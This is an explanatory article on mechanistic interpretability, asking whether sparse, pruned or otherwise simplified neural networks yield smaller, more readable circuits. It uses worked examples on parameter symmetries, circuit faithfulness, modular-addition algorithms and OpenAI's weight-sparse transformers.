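# Are simplified neural networks easier to interpret, verify and turn into readable algorithms?

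## What is a simplified network, and what would make it easier to understand?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the network's input.

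Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on example data, is low. No programmer writes the procedure that turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out from millions or billions of weights. Many networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have many more adjustable parameters than they need to compute the function they have learned. Removing the surplus might make a network easier to understand. Researchers have tried to remove it in several ways, and they have meant several things by "easier to understand".

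### Inside a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each position in the row has its own long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every component reads from this list and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

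stream after layer ℓ = token's initial encoding + everything the attention heads and MLP layers have added up to layer ℓ

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters that is still a standard test model, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

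Before each block, another step called LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard size by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation differs from input to input, so the simple sum above no longer holds. Analysts often treat the standard deviation as a constant, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this shortcut in detail.

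Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced one complete computation through these parts in a small transformer that OpenAI trained on Python code. A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In the model's first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which quote the model predicts.

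### What it means to run an algorithm

A much smaller network is enough to pin the vocabulary down. It has two inputs, three neurons and one output:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)
output = a + b + c

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Correct answers don't establish that the network runs the algorithm "compare the inputs and answer 1 if they differ", because a lookup table with four entries gives the same answers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), from which neurons a and b come, also requires a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. If we intervene by changing something inside the network, run it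 and translate the result, we must get the same outcome as if we had translated the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

Here the algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the inputs differ. The pair (a, b) represents this variable in the network, with equal activations meaning "no" and unequal ones meaning "yes". If we run the network on (0, 0) but overwrite a with 1, the value it has on (1, 0), the output becomes 1. Setting the algorithm's variable to "yes" also gives 1, so the two outputs match.

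An ablation overwrites a node in this way to find out what depends on it. Setting a to zero makes the network wrong on (1, 0) but doesn't change the other three answers. Many studies instead replace the node's value with its average, which for a is 0.25 over the four inputs. The network then outputs 0.25 for (1, 0), the same as for equal inputs. Ablating c doesn't change any of the outputs.

Neurons a and b, with their connections, therefore form a circuit, which is a subset of the network's nodes and edges that produces the behaviour. A node is one unit of the computation, such as a neuron, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. This circuit has six of the network's nine edges.

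Researchers usually grade a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original performance survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a standard form of the score:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything ablated) ÷ (full network's performance − performance with everything ablated)

Performance here is the average output on unequal inputs minus the average output on equal ones. With average-value ablation, a and b together score 1, and a alone scores 0.5. A companion test, completeness, ablates the circuit itself and checks that performance collapses. Both scores depend only on outputs. A fully faithful circuit computes its answers the way the original network does, and Gao and colleagues concede that average-value ablation measures this imperfectly.

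More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this same task and enumerated its possible sub-networks. They found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, most of them incompatible with one another. "The algorithm the network runs" is therefore best taken as shorthand for an algorithm that has passed certain tests.

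### Ways of simplifying a network

- *Sparse training* forces most weights to be exactly zero while the network learns. After each training step, Gao and colleagues zeroed all but the largest entries of every weight matrix. In their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand survived.
- *Pruning* deletes weights or nodes from a network that has already learned. Some researchers prune to compress a whole model, others to isolate the circuit for a single task.
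- *Rewriting the weights* re-expresses them, for instance as a sum of simpler pieces, in the hope that each piece has a recognisable function even where single weights have none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe several such methods under the name parameter decomposition.
- *Distillation* trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original, the teacher. A replacement network is a close relative: a sparse, more readable network that imitates one part of a model.
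- *Translation into a program*, or decompilation, turns weights into code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this for small transformers. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror a transformer's own.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. What a person learns about the student may not be true of the teacher, so applying it to the teacher requires a further argument. Training a sparse network from scratch has the same problem when the goal is to understand an existing dense model, one that uses nearly all its weights.

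### Interpreting, verifying, extracting

Interpreting a network means being able to predict and explain its behaviour. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding its individual components, and nearly all the work on circuits aims at components. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines verifying a network as proving that it has some property on every input in a stated set. Extracting something from a network means isolating a part that can be run or read alone.

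The three-neuron network shows that meeting one of these goals does not guarantee meeting the others. Someone who has studied its circuit on the four test inputs can clearly explain that it compares two numbers. A short proof shows that this explanation holds for all inputs between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2 is never positive there, so c is always zero and the output is exactly the distance between the inputs. But if the inputs can go up to 1.1, the explanation is false. On (1.1, 1.1), neuron c has the value 0.2, and the output is 0.2 even though the inputs are equal. The explanation was correct for the four test inputs, and the extracted circuit still compares numbers correctly, but neither fact proves anything about the full network on the wider range.

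Gao and colleagues studied how a transformer picks one closing bracket for a flat Python list and two for a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. From this explanation, the researchers predicted a mistake nobody had seen. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. Because of these failures, no one can prove that the model closes every nested list correctly.

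Verification can also succeed without interpretation. As *VeriX* (2022) points out, a verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample, and neither result explains why the network makes a particular prediction. An extracted circuit with thousands of edges may run well by itself and still be too big to read.

### Yardsticks, and what they miss

Nonzero weights are the easiest thing to count, but their number doesn't reflect how they are arranged. Deleting neuron c from the small network cuts the count from nine to six, but the comparison between a and b is no easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares the circuits behind the decisions of pruned and unpruned full-scale vision transformers, which classify images. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and they had no fewer nodes.

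The number of edges in a circuit is closer to what a reader would have to trace, but studies define edges differently. Gao and colleagues count each weight as an edge, such as the weight between one neuron and one entry of the residual stream. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) treats whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, so each edge is a channel between two large blocks, and GPT-2 Small has 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. Node counts are even harder to compare across studies, since a node may be a single neuron or an attention head with nearly 200,000 weights.

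A program's length depends on how much its basic operations contain. For example, a program can be one line long and still be unreadable if that line uses a table of ten thousand learned numbers.

Agreement with the original network is a check on the other criteria, because a tiny program that gives the wrong answers doesn't explain the network. For programs, the usual measure is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. The result applies only to the kind of input tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares transformers with simplified versions, such as ones that keep only the main directions in the attention heads' calculations. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less closely on unfamiliar data, including programming languages new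 to the model. Often the simplified version did worse than the original, so someone relying on it would have underestimated what the network could do.

The most direct test of a written description is whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated a version of this test for single weights. They deleted one weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if restoring the weight there recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

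Far fewer weights passed when their rules were tested on new text. On the text used to produce the rules, 37% of sampled nonzero weights passed in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, against 12% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. When a rule had to hold up reliably across ten new samples, these figures fell to 15% and 0.4%. In a second pair of models, which shared one architecture, they were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. This is good evidence that single weights are more readable in sparse models, though a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

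### Why circuit sizes need a common standard

Any circuit can be made smaller by accepting worse performance, down to the empty circuit, which does nothing, so a circuit's size means little unless its performance is also given.

Elimadi trained one version of GPT-2 Small further in the normal way and another with adversarial training, which exposes the model to small worst-case changes to its input. Both versions remained over 99% accurate at completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". He then measured how many edges were needed to recover a given share of each version's performance.

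| Performance recovered | Edges, normal training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the normally trained model appears about twice as simple, and at 95% it appears eight times as complicated. Elimadi tested only a coarse series of sizes, so the models may differ at 85% even though they tied. He also does not regard anything below 85% as a proper circuit. Still, the reversal is far too large to be a result of the coarse series.

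The models being compared also need to be similarly capable. Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes it less capable, and a less capable model might have small circuits simply because it does less. They therefore compared sparse and dense models with similar loss on their general training data, and pruned both to the same loss on each task. After this matching, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits.

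The size of a circuit depends partly on the method used to find it. On the same sentence-completion task in the same network, GPT-2 Small, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a circuit as faithful as the one found by an earlier method, ACDC, with over 2.65 times fewer edges. A published circuit size is therefore an upper limit on how large the circuit needs to be, since another method may find a smaller one.

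## How can surplus parameters hide the algorithm a network runs?

A network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with many settings of its weights. Much of what a reader finds in the weights depends on which of these settings training happened to reach. Surplus weights may duplicate a calculation, cancel one another or have no effect. They may also be left over from an earlier stage of training.

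### Different weights, same function

Some of this freedom exists in every network, even one without surplus parameters. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each order is a different setting of the weights.

ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes its activation but not the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for every hidden neuron. This rescaling doesn't work for some other activation functions, such as tanh.

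*The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that, because of rescaling, the size of a single weight is not always meaningful on its own. A pruning rule that deletes every weight below 0.5 would destroy a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10, but it would keep an equivalent neuron whose two weights are both 1.

Attention heads have a similar symmetry. A head reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so analysts study that product. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the weights of trained networks can also vary without changing the output in less predictable ways, which depend on what the network has learned.

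### Copies and cancelling parts

Suppose a network contains three copies of the same neuron:

output = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(x)

The output weights add up to 1, so the network computes ReLU(x). Deleting one copy at a time gives these results:

| Output weight of the deleted copy | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| none deleted | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 2.6 |

Judging by these ablations, one neuron supplies half the output, another supplies 80% of it and the last reduces it. Each measurement is correct, but no single deletion shows that the function is just ReLU(x). The neurons' apparent roles are also arbitrary, because when neurons share the same input weights, their output weights can change without affecting the function as long as the sum stays the same (*A Tale of Two Symmetries*, 2025). Output weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, would also give ReLU(x).

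Anyone who notices that the three neurons always have the same activation can merge them by adding up their output weights. Rescaling makes the copies harder to recognise. For example, 0.25·ReLU(2x) + 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.6·ReLU(0.5x) is the same function, but now the activations differ. Multiplying each neuron's input weight by its output weight recovers the original output weights, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3.

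In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extend this bookkeeping to any network with one hidden layer. They group the neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary and add up the rescaled output weights in each group. The kinds of symmetry they catalogue can turn one ReLU network into another if and only if the two networks have the same totals and the same leftover linear term.

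A total can also be zero, as in the pair 5·ReLU(x + 3) − 5·ReLU(x + 3). The pair contributes nothing, yet both neurons are strongly active and deleting either one changes the output a great deal. Such pairs also distort a common test of whether two networks are similar, which compares their activations on the same inputs. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but look almost unrelated on this test, and networks that compute different functions but look alike. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights among those that compute the same function removes the ambiguity.

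Cancellation is not always waste, however. Consider two neurons with nearly equal input weights and large, opposite output weights:

100·ReLU(x + 0.01y) − 100·ReLU(x)

At x = 2 and y = 3 this equals 203 − 200 = 3, which is y. At x = −2 both neurons are off and the result is 0. Except when x is very close to zero, the pair outputs y if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, which neither neuron can do alone. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports that ordinary training often moves towards such pairs when a network learns to predict numerical values. An analyst who merged the two neurons because they are nearly identical would delete part of the algorithm.

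### Directions that do not affect the output

We can picture a setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. In the three-copy network, any three output weights that add up to 1 give the same function, and these choices form a plane. A network is degenerate when its weights can move in some direction, as they can within this plane, without changing what it computes.

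Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures degeneracy by the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε raised to a power λ, called the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that many nearby weight settings are almost as good.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with two weights that change by u and v and a loss of (u + v)². The loss stays below ε inside a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were u² + v², the region would be a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically therefore adds ½ to λ, while a direction in which the loss stays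 constant adds nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count. The three-copy network has six weights, three going in and three coming out, but near its current setting only the sum of their products matters, so its effective parameter count is 1. They conjecture that a description that ignored all of a network's degeneracy would need only this many parameters. For real networks, they replace the training loss with the difference from the original network's outputs, because two different functions can have the same loss. They also allow a small tolerance, because they treat a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise.

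They identify three internal causes of degeneracy:

- One neuron's activation may always be a weighted sum of other neurons' activations. The next layer can then take its information from either source.
- Later layers may respond only to certain combinations of a layer's neurons. Changes to the other combinations have no effect.
- Several ReLU neurons may switch on for exactly the same inputs. Within those inputs they act as a linear function, and the network can divide that function among them in many ways.

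Whether a parameter is surplus depends on the inputs. In the earlier network that compares two numbers, neuron c is zero on all four test inputs, so its outgoing weight could have any value without changing the outputs. On the input (1.1, 1.1), however, that weight affects the answer. A direction that is free on one dataset may therefore matter on other inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains how parameter decomposition uses this fact to look for pieces of the weights that matter on some inputs and not on others.

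Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to which components carry out a computation. Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, using a task that requires closing nested brackets. At 154 points in training, they measured how sharply the predictions changed when they moved the weights of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers, and compared this with the effect of removing that component's output. Changes in the two measures were correlated (median 0.51), but most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. Other measures from the same analysis were more specific to individual components.

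### Leftovers, and two ways of adding on a clock

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1. It has become a standard test for interpretability because small networks can learn it perfectly. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small transformer first memorises its training examples, then builds a general algorithm while the memorised answers are still in place. The network does well on sums it has not seen only after weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step, has removed the memorised answers.

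The clean-up may be incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues note that ablating some parts of a modular-addition network of this kind lowers the loss. Explaining every weight in such a network would include explaining its noise.

The general algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is called the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it and a rival algorithm, using sums that wrap round at 59 instead of at 12 as on a clock. Both algorithms first place each number t on a circle at angle wt. The constant w sets the angle between consecutive numbers, and one network may use several circles with different values of w.

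The Clock adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is the correct sum:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre:

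Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

Networks compensate by running several copies of the algorithm, each with a different circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network needed three circles to reach 100%. Unlike the copies in the ReLU example, these make different errors, so combining them improves accuracy. Deleting all but one would make the network easier to read but much worse at addition.

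The Pizza network had three more circles, which by themselves got only 16.7% of sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these formed early in training to compensate for the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. The extra circles are still plainly visible in the network's representation of numbers. If the conjecture is right, a recognisable structure can survive after the network has mostly stopped using it.

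Small design choices appeared to determine which algorithm a network learned. Networks with constant attention, which always gives every position the same weight, tended towards the Pizza, while those with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock. Wider networks needed to rely more on ordinary attention before the Clock became the more common result. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task used circles. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms unexplained.

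*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. It groups neurons that work with the same circle and studies each group as a whole. In the original Clock and Pizza networks, it finds that the inputs to such a group form the same flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the paper concludes that the Clock does not occur naturally.

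*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

The two sides are partly describing different things. Zhong and colleagues measured how a network's output scores respond to small changes in each of the two input numbers. The responses were 99% symmetrical in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network, and this difference remains even if the networks share a first-layer representation. Whether they run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

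### Several circuits for one behaviour

Language models are too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but researchers can find one circuit for a task and then look for another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 for the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and penalised the search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

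Chen and colleagues found a result that closely resembles the problem with the three ReLU copies. They identified three edges that are enough, without the rest of the model, to get 86.7% of the sentences right. Deleting any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two cuts it to about 31%. Deleting one edge at a time would therefore suggest that none of the three matters.

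The variety is partly due to a lenient test. A circuit passed if it made the right name more likely than the wrong one, even if the rest of its output was nothing like the model's. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this goal with the stricter one of matching all the model's output probabilities. The lowest overlap between circuits from different runs was 6% with the lenient goal and 34% with the stricter one.

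Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. Circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, even though they looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups of circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common-token and rare-token prompts did not disrupt the computation either.

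Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did separate the two mechanisms. Real differences also occur within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants across three models and finds that a circuit for one variant often fails on another. In some pairs, neither circuit works on the other's inputs. A small overlap in edges is therefore weak evidence that two circuits run different algorithms, and running each circuit on the other's inputs is a much better test.

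The same uncertainty affects small groups of neurons. Yavuz (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as one leading from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with their values on the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of the right answer.

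In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about the particular city. The large effect of zeroing a neuron can therefore mislead researchers about what it contributes.

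If one algorithm has many possible implementations, it makes sense to compare whole families of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They made 100 variants of each and tested whether the variants' internal activations revealed which algorithm they ran. A score near 1 means two families are indistinguishable. The four algorithms based on sorting scored an average of 0.43 against one another, but only 0.01 against the two based on counting. The method can detect a shared algorithm without a description of it, though its success here depended on having many variants known to run the same procedure.

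### Too many parameters, or too few dimensions?

Redundancy is easy to confuse with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". Redundancy spreads one feature over several neurons, whereas superposition makes each neuron contribute to several features. Both make single neurons hard to interpret, but redundancy comes from having too many parameters and superposition from having too few dimensions.

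A network can store three features in two dimensions by representing them as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The three features can therefore share two dimensions without errors as long as they appear one at a time. If the first two appear together at full strength, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

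Widening the network to three dimensions would make room for each feature to have its own axis, which may reduce superposition. But training might not use the extra room this way, and a larger network may learn more features that fill it.

Widening a network also creates more opportunities for redundancy. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks just wide enough for their task, whose perfect solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. They proved that adding one neuron to each layer joins all these points into a connected surface of solutions.

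Surplus parameters also increase the number of possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute a single logic gate and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the largest circuits. The number fell when a network of fixed width had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four. The number of explanations therefore depends on how much capacity a network has beyond what its tasks require.

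Overparameterisation is therefore only part of what obscures a network's algorithm. Even the networks with two neurons per layer typically had dozens of explanations, and Theiss and colleagues proved that some of the ambiguity exists in networks with no surplus neurons. Removing too many neurons could also force features to share the ones that remain.

Chen and colleagues attribute the many circuits in GPT-2 to superposition. They argue that each edge adds a small amount to the model's decision, and that many different sets of edges add up to nearly the same total. Their proof assumes the model behaves almost linearly near a given input. It shows that alternative circuits exist, but not that superposition is the main reason for them in practice.

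A network with many neurons but few connections might avoid both problems, because each feature could have its own neuron and the network would have few spare weights for making copies. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers are a test of this idea, and the wider ones had smaller circuits.

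## Does training with mostly zero weights produce simpler circuits?

A weight of exactly zero removes a connection, so a neuron with five nonzero weights has only five connections to trace, however large the network is. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with mostly zero weights and found much smaller circuits in them than in comparable dense models. Later studies also found sparse models easier to read in some respects, but cast doubt on whether the method for isolating circuits finds the ones the models actually use.

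### Training a sparse transformer

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. Training starts with all the weights in use. After each training step, the procedure keeps the entries of each weight matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two weights in the row 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7 gives 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7.

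A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) still calculates an update for every weight. If the next update adds 0.8 to the third weight and leaves the others unchanged, the third weight replaces the fourth among the nonzero weights. The set of active connections can therefore change during training. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero falls gradually over the first half of training.

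The method also limits activations, so only about a quarter of the values can be nonzero wherever a component reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back. The only dense part of the model is a table of how often each token follows each other token. The table is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store the information it contains.

The training text was Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models, and Gao and colleagues designed part of it to be especially simple and repetitive. They hoped this would make circuits easier to find in small models but did not test how much it helped. A model trained on ordinary code might have messier circuits.

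### Isolating the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quote. In another, it has to continue with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

They then pruned the model separately for each task, to isolate a circuit and not to compress the model. Their nodes are very small: a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Every node gets an adjustable number. If the number is above zero, the node works normally, and if it is below zero, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the general training data. A search adjusts these numbers to minimise

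task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

and then picks the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The search for circuits tuned its settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. It also scaled and shifted the circuit's final output scores to make its probabilities more accurate, a step that Gao and colleagues say may or may not be justified. This freedom helps the search find small circuits, but it also creates more chances to find a set of nodes that happens to do the task even though the full model does it another way.

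### Smaller circuits, at a price in capability

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and similarly capable dense models, mentioned earlier, is in the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. It was about the same at every target loss. The circuits also passed the test of completeness, or necessity, because performance on the tasks collapsed when the researchers ablated the circuits.

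Keeping most weights at zero during training seems to matter, since *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that deleting weights from vision transformers after training did not shrink their circuits.

Changing the model or its training affects capability and circuit size in different ways:

| Change | Loss on general text | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
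| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the most encouraging. In a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights, those weights are spread across more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections. Restricting the activations helps only up to a point, after which the loss of capability outweighs the benefit of smaller circuits.

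The third row is less welcome, because it means that a better-trained model can be harder to read.

### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues examined the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the examples show what sparse training can achieve rather than what it typically achieves.

The string-closing circuit uses an attention head and the two neurons described earlier, one that detects opening quotes and one that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. An attention head compares a query, calculated at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote-type neuron supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant.

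As an invented example, suppose the opening quote has a match score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The head takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so the opening quote gets e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for anything else, the head outputs either +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output favours a closing double quote, and a negative output favours a closing single quote.

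The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has more nodes than you would expect from the description because reads from and writes to the residual stream count as separate nodes.

Two checks used the full, unpruned model on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output. One residual stream value in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was so clean, and they note that other nodes have less consistent meanings.

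The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other inputs. Forty-one edges are few enough that someone might be able to work out the whole mechanism without knowing in advance which task to look for.

### A circuit that counts brackets

The circuit for closing nested lists, outlined earlier, is more complicated. It has three steps:

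1. The encoding of an open bracket sets a signal in three channels of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 pays equal attention to all the preceding tokens, which amounts to averaging the signal. It writes the result as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer. The head has a learned constant, called an attention sink, that competes with the tokens for attention. In a flat list the sink wins and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list the tokens win, and the head signals that two closing brackets are needed.

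Relying on the average can make the model misjudge whether a list is nested. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. The model correctly treats a list with one open bracket in ten tokens (0.1) as flat and one with two in ten (0.2) as nested. But two open brackets in forty tokens average only 0.05, so the model will close a long nested list as if it were flat. A stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list causes the opposite mistake by raising the average to 0.2.

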